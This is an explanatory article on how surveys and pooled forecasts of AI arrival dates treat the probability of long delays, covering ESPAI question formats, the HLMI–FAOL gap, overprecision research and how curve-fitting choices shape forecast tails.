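# How pooled forecasts of AI timelines treat the chance of long delays

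## What a timeline forecast says about late arrival

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Survey teams, forecasting platforms and small modelling groups publish these forecasts, and governments, companies and charities use them to judge what to prepare for and how soon. Most forecasts reach the public as a single year, which usually summarises a spread of probability over many years. That spread often combines the answers of hundreds or thousands of people. In a long delay, the technology arrives decades after the headline year or never arrives. A pooled forecast can have a sensible central date and still give long delays too little or too much probability.

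### What the forecasts are about

A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach a milestone, which is a defined capability. AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers about two milestones in its repeated Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The definitions sound similar, but the median forecasts in the 2023 survey were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. The review also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but the survey's definition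 requires only that people could build the machines, whether or not employers use them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, so a date for its arrival gives little information unless the definition is also known. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, proven forecasters and the public. Its post *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* sets a more demanding test. One of the two criteria is that a commercially available system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines AGI as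 a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A forecast date also depends on which stage the forecaster has in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when it starts to measurably affect society. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

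### From a curve to a single year

Write T for the date on which the milestone arrives. The cumulative curve F(t) gives the probability that it has arrived by date t, and the survival curve S(t) gives the probability that it has not:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t), S(t) = 1 − F(t).

A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2040 has F(2040) = 0.6 and S(2040) = 0.4. The right tail of the forecast covers arrival much later than the median, or no arrival at all. S(t) at distant dates shows how much probability the tail holds.

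Several summary numbers come from the same curve. A quantile is the date at which F reaches a chosen probability. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival, and the median is the date at which F reaches 50%. An 80% interval normally runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on each side. The mode is the most likely single year, where F climbs most steeply. The mean is the average date weighted by probability. If t counts years from today, the mean wait equals the area under the survival curve, ∫ S(t) dt from zero to infinity, so any probability in the tail adds to it.

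Forecasts of arrival dates are rarely symmetric, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive arbitrarily late. Their mode, median and mean therefore usually differ, whereas the three coincide on a symmetric curve with a single peak. In an invented example, two forecasters both give a median wait of ten years. Each uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a normal distribution. The standard deviation of that logarithm, here called the spread, is 1 for one forecaster and 1.5 for the other.

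| Wait from today | Spread 1 | Spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Median | 10 years | 10 years |
| Mean | 16.5 years | 30.8 years |
| 80% interval | 2.8 to 36 years | 1.5 to 68 years |
| Chance of a wait over 50 years | 5% | 14% |

The two curves have the same median, but the wider one has a later mean, a longer tail and an earlier mode. A reader who knew only each forecaster's most likely year would think the forecaster with the wider curve expected the milestone sooner.

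Newspapers have confused these numbers. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere that compared the group's old modal year with the date its new model produces when every input is set to its median. That date is not a mode, and it can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario, moved his median for AGI from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026.

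### Two curves with long tails

Kokotajlo is among the best-known advocates of short timelines, but his forecast covers a wide range of dates. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) describes Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

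Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance that the milestone arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. The chance that it has not arrived is therefore 72% when the current term ends in January 2029, 37% four years later, and 24% in January 2037. A newspaper could correctly report the median as 2030 and still leave readers unaware of a one-in-four chance of waiting more than a decade.

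Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. The interval starts about 9 years before the median and ends about 88 years after it. He kept the 2038 median when Robert Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in July. The eight-year gap between Ord's median and Kokotajlo's is not an exact measure of how much they disagree, because Ord forecasts a later stage, when AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress.

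Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold a curve of this shape, because informed people disagree widely about the date and anyone with a narrow range would have to be very confident that they see the matter more clearly than their peers. He adds that many of those peers hold broad distributions themselves. In a collection of leading estimates that the research organisation Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. These forecasters work on the subject professionally and draw whole curves, so their intervals do not show how wide a typical survey respondent's range is.

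### Probability left on "never"

Some forecasters doubt that the milestone will ever arrive. Their cumulative curve should then level off below 100%. If p is the probability that the milestone arrives at all, and G(t) is the cumulative curve on the assumption that it does, then

F(t) = p × G(t).

As t grows, F approaches p and S approaches 1 − p. If p = 0.85, for instance, F never reaches 90%, so the forecast has no 90th percentile. The mean wait is infinite whenever p is below 1. An analyst who fits such a forecast to a curve that rises to 100% treats the chance of no arrival as a chance of late arrival.

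LEAP's AGI question asks separately about whether AGI will arrive and when. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that respondents state the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expect this if it happens. Suppose a respondent answers 80% and gives 2050 as the median year. Her unconditional probability by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her unconditional median is later, at the date by which her conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The remaining 20% covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival ever, and her answers do not show how she would divide it between them. A headline that gives only "2050" omits that 20% and makes her median look earlier than it is.

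### Wide, sharp and calibrated

Whether a forecast's tail is heavy enough depends on outcomes. Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Sharpness is how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability, regardless of outcomes. Anyone can make a forecast sharp by ignoring doubt, so sharpness is a merit only if the forecaster is also calibrated.

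Dispersion is the width of a forecast. If the width is right, about 80% of outcomes over many questions should fall inside the 80% intervals. The forecasts are underdispersed, or too narrow, if only half do, and overdispersed, or too wide, if nearly all do.

A more detailed check uses the whole curve: for each event that has happened, the analyst reads off F at the actual date. Calibrated forecasts give values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values clustered near both ends suggest that the curves are too narrow. If the values cluster only near 1, the events came late relative to the forecasts, and moving the curves later may help more than widening them. A thin right tail can therefore result from overconfidence or from a centre that is too early.

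Forecasters have had few chances to run this check on AI milestones. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Kokotajlo's and Ord's broad curves show that both take delay seriously, but no set of outcomes yet shows whether they give it the right probability.

### Where the tail can shrink

A pooled forecast results from many decisions. Someone words the question and defines the milestone. Respondents then turn their beliefs into a few numbers, a step called elicitation. ESPAI asks some respondents for probabilities at fixed dates and others for dates at fixed probabilities. An analyst fits a continuous curve to each set of answers and combines the curves into one. An author then chooses which condition and which summary number to publish. Much later, someone may be able to check the forecast against events and correct the method.

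The complaint that such forecasts underweight delay combines three claims about this process. One is that individuals give ranges that are too narrow. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, suspected this of the group's own model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model gives a 70% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead thought those figures were too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%, which almost doubled the chance that no automated coder exists by January 2035. He relied on judgement, and had no outcome to test either set of figures against.

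Another claim is that pooling discards a tail that individual forecasts included. Taking the median answer at each date ignores how far the most doubtful respondents are from the middle, whereas averaging takes this into account. The tail can be lost even if every respondent is perfectly calibrated. But averaging forecasts that disagree can also produce a broader forecast than any one of them.

The remaining claim concerns omission, through a condition attached to the forecast or through the choice of headline. The AI Futures Project decided in August 2026 that its forecasts would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it. The group considers this more informative than guessing at the likelihood of various slowdowns, and it states the condition openly. A reader who wants the actual arrival date has to put the slowdowns back. If q is the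 chance of a slowdown, then

S(t) = (1 − q) × S(t without slowdown) + q × S(t with slowdown).

If the survival probability were 10% without a slowdown and 50% with one, and the chance of a slowdown were 30%, the overall survival probability would be 22%, more than twice the figure conditional on no slowdown. Headlines can also make late arrival seem less likely than forecasters think it is, even when the forecasts have no formal condition. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents evidence that writers have reported the HLMI results far more widely than the FAOL results, which give much later dates.

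Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. Proof that people are overconfident would not show that a pooling rule loses probability, and a headline can be faulty even when the curve it summarizes is excellent.

### Why planners need the tail

If a project takes t years to produce results and becomes worthless once transformative AI arrives, its expected value is multiplied by S(t), the chance that transformative AI has not arrived within t years. Ord gives the example of a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Errors in the tail of the survival curve change the estimated value of long projects in the same proportion. If the true chance of waiting more than twenty years is 30% but is only 10% on a pooled curve,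 a planner who uses that curve will value twenty-year projects at a third of their correct expected value.

Ord also expects the world to be different if arrival is late. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and public opinion about AI may have hardened. He urges governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk neglect efforts that need five years or more, such as new research fields and organisations.

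One commenter accepted Ord's broad distribution and still concluded that most people should concentrate on short timelines. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at about 50%, and argued that effort matters more if AI comes soon, because fewer people are working on the problem, the danger is greater, and people can plan around current conditions. Work aimed at an early date would also remain useful if AI came later, more so than long-range work would if AI came early. On this view, the effect of an hour's work in each scenario can outweigh the probability of delay.

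Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its publisher labels as rough, disputes part of that reasoning. It estimates that efforts to prevent an AI takeover achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years, with the early end of that range best for direct work and the later end best for funding. Other efforts to improve the future probably achieve most if automation takes more than 10 years, partly because humanity is then more likely to have avoided a takeover. Ord granted in the interview with Wiblin that work on short timelines has special advantages. He wants individuals to specialise in different timelines so that the community as a whole covers the range, which requires an estimate of how likely the longest timelines are.

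## How the form of the question changes the tail

Respondents have to turn a loose expectation into numbers, and the numbers they give depend partly on how the question is worded. ESPAI offers unusually good evidence of this because its organisers assign the wording at random. In the 2023 round, people asked to name dates for given probabilities expected an even chance of HLMI about twice as soon as people asked to name probabilities for given dates. The comparison is still useful even though the forecasts are three years old, because both groups answered in the same month and had seen the same news.

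### Two ways to ask for one belief

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Half answered fixed-probabilities questions, which asked for the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half answered fixed-years questions, which asked for the chance that it would be feasible within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

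Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two formats in equal proportions, and each person kept the same format throughout. For HLMI, they analysed 875 fixed-probabilities responses and 837 fixed-years responses. Fewer people were asked about full automation of labor, which drew 774 responses across both formats. Random groups of this size should hold similar beliefs on average, so if their answers differ by decades, the form of the question is the likely cause.

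Neither format covers the whole curve. A fixed-probabilities respondent gives her 90% date but cannot say how she would spread the last 10%. If she thinks the milestone has less than a 90% chance of ever arriving, she has to type "never" or "infinity" into a box meant for a number. A fixed-years respondent stops at the last date on the form. For HLMI that date is 40 years away instead of 50, because the organisers kept a mistake from an earlier survey so that the rounds would stay comparable. Someone who gives 60% at 40 years cannot show whether the other 40% stands for arrival in year 45, in year 400 or not at all.

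Few people seem to have typed "never" for HLMI. Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100,000,000 years, which makes them detectable in the averages that AI Impacts published. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is 457,000 years, almost exactly what four such answers among 875 would produce. The mean for a 50% chance is about 1,300 years. A single "never" would have pushed that mean above 114,000, so apparently everyone in this group expected the chance of HLMI to reach 50% eventually.

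### What the two groups answered

The table gives the 2023 answers before any curve fitting. The range after each median runs from the 15th to the 85th percentile of answers.

| Question | HLMI: median (middle 70%) | FAOL: median (middle 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
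| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0 to 50%) | 0% (0 to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4 to 75%) | 2% (0 to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% (10 to 95%) | 10% (0 to 60%) |

For HLMI, the median fixed-probabilities answers give a 10% chance of a wait longer than 50 years, while the median fixed-years answers give a 50% chance of a wait longer than 40 years. Each median comes from a separate question, so the three medians in each format may not describe any one respondent. Even so, a planner would think a long delay unlikely based on the fixed-probabilities answers, but an even bet based on the fixed-years answers.

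The gap remained after Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The fixed-probabilities group then gave an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the fixed-years group within 34 years. Counted from 2023, those dates are 2040 and 2057. Merging the two groups produces the well-known median of 2047. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13-year drop in the pooled median between 2022 and 2023, which the paper's abstract presents as a main result. Fixed-years questions had also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

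The effect also appears for narrower milestones. AI Impacts reports that the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that the occupation of retail salesperson would be fully automated by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, 2043 was a late answer to the 50% question, at the 85th percentile. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance by 2073, which is later than even the 85th-percentile answer to the 90% question.

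The same example shows that fixed-years questions do not always produce a thick tail. More than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance of automation by 2073, which leaves no probability for later arrival. The fixed-probabilities format allows no equivalent answer, because it has no question about when automation becomes certain. People in both groups also disagreed widely. For example, the middle half of fixed-years answers for 2043 ranged from 30% to 90%.

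### A later curve or a wider one

The HLMI answers allow a rough check on whether the format changes the width of the forecast or its centre. Doubling the median number of years for each probability in the fixed-probabilities group gives 10% at 10 years, 50% at 40 and 90% at 100. The medians in the fixed-years group are also 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40.

The match also holds at 20 years, the remaining date. Twenty years on the doubled curve corresponds to 10 years on the original, which is halfway between 5 and 20 on a logarithmic scale. The probability is therefore halfway between 10% and 50%, or 30%, the same as the median fixed-years answer for 20 years.

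Over the dates that both groups covered, the fixed-years forecast looks like the fixed-probabilities forecast with every waiting time doubled. Its range is wider in years but about the same in proportion to the median. The original medians give a 10% chance of a wait longer than 50 years, while the doubled curve, read with the same interpolation, gives about 40%. Most of the two groups' disagreement about long delays could therefore come from disagreement about the centre of the forecast.

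The FAOL answers fit this pattern less closely. The fixed-probabilities group reached a 10% chance at 40 years and the fixed-years group at 50, a much smaller gap. The two groups cannot be compared beyond that point, because the median fixed-years respondent had given only 10% by the last date on the form. The other 90% could fall anywhere from the 51st year onward, and where it is placed depends on the curve an analyst fits.

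The median fixed-probabilities answers for FAOL span an oddly narrow range, with the 50% date 70 years away and the 90% date only 30 years later. The 90% date is less than one and a half times as far away as the 50% date, compared with two and a half times for HLMI, though one might expect the more distant milestone to have the proportionally wider range. Rounding probably contributes, since 50 and 100 years are natural answers for someone who means "a long time", but a respondent who rounds to 100 still gives little chance to an arrival in the 23rd century.

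### Tasks and occupations

The choice between HLMI and FAOL has an even larger effect than the choice of format. The pooled 2023 medians are 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years, and the gap is wider at higher probabilities. Using the original method of fitting and averaging, AI Impacts puts the date for an 80% chance at 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. The 2843 date depends heavily on the fitted curve, but most methods will produce a long tail from the raw FAOL answers.

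These results are hard to reconcile with the definitions. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive at most slightly later than HLMI and be at least about as likely by any given date, but the pooled answers put it decades later. Both questions concern feasibility alone, so slow adoption should not explain the gap.

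The two blocks of questions also differ in other ways. Only the HLMI block includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL block starts with questions about four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). Respondents then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and say when that will happen, before they answer the general question. People who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may find a long delay easier to imagine than people who go straight to "every task".

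An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), lists further possibilities. Respondents might think of physical work when asked about occupations but overlook it when asked about tasks. They might also read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite its wording, as Sarma and colleagues did. The survey did not vary these features one at a time, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

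The gap between the HLMI and FAOL medians has narrowed but is still large. It was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the round that AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents gave pooled medians of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, a gap of 56 years. The survey's organisers still could not fully explain the gap. They also thought that researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the venues the survey samples from. If company researchers expect faster progress than academics, both dates are later than they would be for the whole field.

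Readers rarely see both milestones. Tom Adamczewski, who wrote the analysis for AI Impacts, looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones; six reported only HLMI and one reported both. The sample is small, and only the HLMI figure may have been relevant to some of them. But people who learned about the survey from these papers would usually have seen only the earlier date and the thinner tail.

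Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combining the answers with equal weight. In his preferred analysis, which also changes the fitting and pooling methods, the combined median is 2073. He argues that a single headline figure makes it harder for readers to pick the result that suits them.

One could object that the merged figure averages over an unexplained contradiction and so describes an opinion nobody holds. Adamczewski replies that the published HLMI curve already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups, which has the same problem. Anyone who objects on principle to combining wordings should therefore also object to the 2047 figure. He has only moderate confidence in the change. His reply also does not settle whether respondents understood the two milestones as the same event. If they did not, the combined curve mixes forecasts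 of different events.

### Why stated ranges are too narrow

Psychologists have compared similar question formats on quantities with known answers, where they can count how often a stated range contains the truth. This share, called the hit rate, is usually far below 80% for 80% intervals. Researchers call this error overprecision, which means claiming to know a quantity more exactly than one does.

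In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people to give ranges for numerical facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. They considered two explanations for why the ranges contained the true answer too rarely. The ranges might be about the right width on average but vary from question to question, which would reduce the number of hits because a range that is too narrow loses more hits than an equally overwide range gains. Or the ranges might be systematically too narrow for what people know. Both effects contributed, but the second was the main cause. In some cases the ranges were only 40% as wide as good calibration required.

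The wording of the question made a large difference. People were most overconfident when they gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. They did better when they were asked for the low and high ends separately, and better still when they also gave a median. Soll and Klayman suggest that each separate question prompts a fresh search of memory, so a person asked for a high value thinks of reasons why the answer might be high. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers and stated their confidence than when they set ranges.

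In ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format, respondents give a low date, a median and a high date separately. This resembles the best of the three interval formats, so the ranges may be less narrow than the classic results suggest. In the fixed-years format, respondents estimate how likely a stated event is, which is closer to judging a given answer than to producing a range.

Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) made a more direct comparison in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*. They tested two ways of eliciting a whole probability curve. One method fixed the probability, shown on a wheel, and used participants' choices to find the matching value of an uncertain quantity. The other fixed the value and used participants' choices to find its probability. Fixing the value gave slightly but consistently better results. The curves were less often inconsistent, and the estimates were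 more accurate and more precise. Most participants also preferred this method, and it was a little faster.

That result is modest evidence for ESPAI's fixed-years format. Participants made repeated comparisons that gradually narrowed down each point, whereas ESPAI respondents typed three numbers into a form. The advantage was also slight, while answers from the two ESPAI formats differ by a factor of two. A small gain in accuracy on quantities that researchers can soon check is weak evidence about which group of AI experts is more accurate about an event decades away.

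ESPAI's answers contain an indirect sign of overprecision. Among respondents asked the fixed-probabilities question, the median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI were 5 and 50 years away. The middle 70% of that group gave 50% dates between 7 and 50 years away, so the experts' 50% dates are spread about as widely as a typical expert's 80% interval. Grace and colleagues note that when answers differ this much, only some can be close to the truth. Experts who know that their colleagues disagree this widely would seem to have reason to give broader ranges. But respondents may differ in what they know, and some may have good grounds for a narrow range, so the comparison cannot show how often their ranges would contain the true date.

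### Putting a number on the whole range

Both ESPAI formats let a respondent finish without considering very late arrival. *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) tests a method that prevents this. The researcher divides the full range of possible outcomes into bins, and the participant gives each bin a probability, with the total adding to 100%. The researcher then calculates an interval from those probabilities, so the participant doesn't have to choose its endpoints.

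In one experiment by Haran and colleagues, people forecast a temperature. When they stated 90% intervals in the ordinary way, the intervals contained the true temperature about 30% of the time. When the researchers derived 90% intervals from the probabilities people assigned to bins covering the whole range, the figure was about 74%. These intervals were still too narrow, but most of the error was gone. The improvement held when the researchers changed the width of the range and the number of bins. People who had used the bins first also gave better ordinary intervals afterwards, which suggests that considering the whole range changed how they thought about the question, not only how the intervals were calculated.

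For an AI milestone, the bins might include "41 to 100 years", "more than 100 years" and "never". A respondent could still put zero in each, but would have to do so deliberately. The answers would also separate very late arrival from no arrival, which neither ESPAI format does. Unlike a temperature, the date of an AI milestone has no natural limits, so the survey designer has to decide where the bins end and how finely to divide the distant future.

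That decision can create a tail as well as reveal one. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they are given. Suppose a form has three bins: up to 10 years, 11 to 40 years, and later or never. A person who knows nothing and splits her probability evenly puts a third of it beyond 40 years. If the designer divides the last bin into the three categories above, she puts 60% beyond 40 years. Real experts would not split their answers so evenly, but a smaller bias in this direction could still matter for a tail of 10 or 20%. Researchers could measure the bias by giving randomly assigned groups different bins.

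### Whether either ESPAI format is less biased

Grace and colleagues said in their preprint that they did not know which format was more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight, which is a reasonable choice in that case. Part of the spread in the pooled curve therefore comes from the wording, and a survey with only one format would have produced a different tail even with the same population.

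Research on intervals gives some reason to distrust the late end of the fixed-probabilities answers. People asked for a 90% date usually give one that is too early, which suggests that 50 years is too early for HLMI. If the error were as severe as in the worst cases in Soll and Klayman's experiments, the 90% date would be about 75 years after the median instead of 30. Their participants were answering general-knowledge questions, so this figure only illustrates how large the error could be.

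Fixed-years questions also distort answers, in some ways that make the tail too thick. Respondents may take the dates on the form, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, as the sensible range over which to spread their probability. Someone with no clear view may answer 50% for the 40-year date to mean "I don't know", and an analyst will read that as an even chance of a wait longer than 40 years.

Some respondents also seem to have misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell as time passed, which is impossible for a cumulative chance. In some answers the probabilities added to 100%, as if the respondent had divided the total among separate periods. The filter catches such a respondent only if her numbers fall at least once in the survey. If she writes 10%, 30% and 60% for HLMI, she means that it is certain to arrive within 40 years,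 but the analysis records a 40% chance that it takes longer.

The larger difficulty is that the psychological findings concern the width of a forecast, while the two ESPAI groups differ mainly in its centre. Evidence that people's ranges are too narrow doesn't show whether 17 years or 34 is the better median. Correcting only the width of the fixed-probabilities answers would lengthen their tail but leave an even chance of HLMI by 2040. The fixed-years group's ranges could have exactly the right width and still be 17 years too late at every probability.

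By the December 2024 round, the pooled median had moved earlier, to 2042, close to the 2040 that the fixed-probabilities group gave a year before. Researchers had seen another year of rapid progress by then, so the change may reflect new information rather than a fault in the fixed-years questions. A change of opinion also cannot show which forecast was calibrated. For long delays in particular, neither format has been shown to be less biased. Publishing the two groups' curves side by side, as Grace and colleagues did for HLMI in an appendix, at least lets readers see how much of the tail depends on the wording.

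## What fills in the tail beyond the last answer

An analyst fits a continuous curve through or near a respondent's three ESPAI answers, each of which pairs a year with a probability. The answers constrain the curve between the first point and the last, but beyond the last point its shape depends on the formula the analyst picked. That region holds 10% of the probability in a fixed-probabilities forecast and often far more in a fixed-years one.

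Analysts have good reasons to draw the curve anyway. Tom Adamczewski's analysis for AI Impacts explains that fixed-years questions refer to different calendar years in each round, and that analysts can't merge the two question formats without turning every answer into a full curve. But respondents typed their numbers into text boxes and never saw the resulting curve, so they couldn't object to its tail.

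### Fitting a gamma curve to three answers

Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves often applied to waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and its cumulative curve is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, from u = 0 to u = t/θ,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve rise to exactly 100%. For each respondent, they chose the k and θ that gave the smallest total squared error over the three answers:

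[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]².

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that when the curve could not match all three, this method tended to fit two of them closely and miss the third by a wide margin. In the worst cases, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The curve cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

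Squared error allows this because it measures only the distance in percentage points. If a respondent answered 90%, fitted values of 80% and 99.98% are both about ten points away and add about the same error. But the first doubles the respondent's chance of a longer wait from 10% to 20%, while the second cuts it to 0.02%.

Adamczewski proposes replacing squared error with log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily:

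−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))].

For an answer of 90%, the extra penalty for a fitted 99.98% is then about fifteen times the extra penalty for a fitted 80%. His other remedy is to replace the gamma family with flexible curves that pass smoothly through all three points. He developed the method himself and keeps it proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves. Either change would help the respondent with the 150-year answer. The flexible curve restores her full 10% chance of a date after year 150, but her answers give no information about how to distribute that 10% over later years.

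### Four curves through the same answers

Suppose a respondent gives a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50. These were the median HLMI answers in the fixed-probabilities group in 2023. The gamma family can match both points, with k = 1.68 and θ = 14.7. So can three other common families, written here as survival curves:

Weibull: S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^c), with c = 1.31 and λ = 26.5

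Lognormal: S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/20)/σ), with σ = 0.715

Log-logistic: S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/20)^β), with β = 2.40

Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution.

| Chance of a wait longer than | 35 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 24% | 10% | 0.3% | under 0.0001% |
| Gamma | 23% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.0008% |
| Lognormal | 22% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| Log-logistic | 21% | 10% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

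The curves nearly agree at 35 years, which falls between the two answers. The log-logistic figure is about six times the Weibull figure at 100 years and thousands of times as large at 200 years.

The families differ in the chance they give the milestone once a century has passed without it. On the Weibull curve, the chance of it arriving in the next year is then about 7% and keeps rising, while on the log-logistic curve it is about 2% and falling. Someone who would take a century of failure as a sign that the problem is very hard should prefer a falling chance, while someone who expects research to accumulate until it succeeds might prefer a rising one. ESPAI has no question about this, so the assumption comes from the choice of family rather than from the respondents.

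The remaining answer, the 10% date, is a poor guide to the tail. The median answer was 5 years. The Weibull and gamma curves reach 10% at about that date, while the lognormal and log-logistic curves reach it at 8 years. An analyst who wanted the closest fit would therefore choose Weibull or gamma, the two families with the thinnest tails. A belief about the next five years would then determine the estimated chance of waiting more than a hundred, although the two have little to do with each other.

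All four families also rise to 100%, which rules out any chance that the milestone never arrives. If this respondent thought that chance was 5%, a Weibull curve levelling off at 95% could match the same two answers. It would leave about a 5% chance that the milestone takes more than 100 years, fifteen times the chance under the ordinary Weibull curve. Her answers are compatible with any figure from 0 to 10%.

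Some forecasters give their own ceiling for the cumulative probability of AGI. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, put the chance that AGI ever arrives at between 80% and 90%, because a catastrophe might permanently damage civilisation first. The group called this estimate very uncertain, but it gives an analyst a reason to cap the curve at 80% or 90% that extrapolation from earlier dates could not provide.

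A similar problem arises when a forecaster's reasons for late dates differ from those for early ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Measured trends support his early dates, and shortages of computing power or limits on machine memory could delay arrival. For dates after 2045, he cites a residual worry that he is wrong about everything and his respect for smart people who expect slow change. A curve fitted to his three points would extend the pattern of the earlier dates past 2045, where he no longer relies on it.

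The choice of formula matters even more for fixed-years answers about FAOL. The median answers in 2023 were a 2% chance within 20 years and 10% within 50. A Weibull curve through those points reaches 50% after about 140 years and 90% after about 280, while a lognormal curve takes about 230 and 1,050 years. An analyst could learn almost nothing about a respondent's median, let alone her tail, from these two answers.

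### Why better fitting barely moved the pooled curve

After finding such poor individual fits, Adamczewski expected the pooled results to change more than they did. Using log loss hardly changed them, and flexible curves changed them only slightly more. He also tried other standard families of distributions, including the Weibull, and none had a dramatic effect. He suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable, but admits he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

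Averaging forecasts can make the choice of curve matter much less, as an invented panel shows. Half its members give the answers used above, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50. The other half expect everything to take four times as long, giving 50% within 80 years and 90% within 200. The panel's average chance of a wait longer than 100 years is 19.9% with Weibull curves and 19.5% with log-logistic curves. The two curves differ sixfold for the first group alone, but this barely affects the average because nearly all the remaining probability comes from the second group. For that group, 100 years falls between its two answers, which limits how much the curves can differ there.

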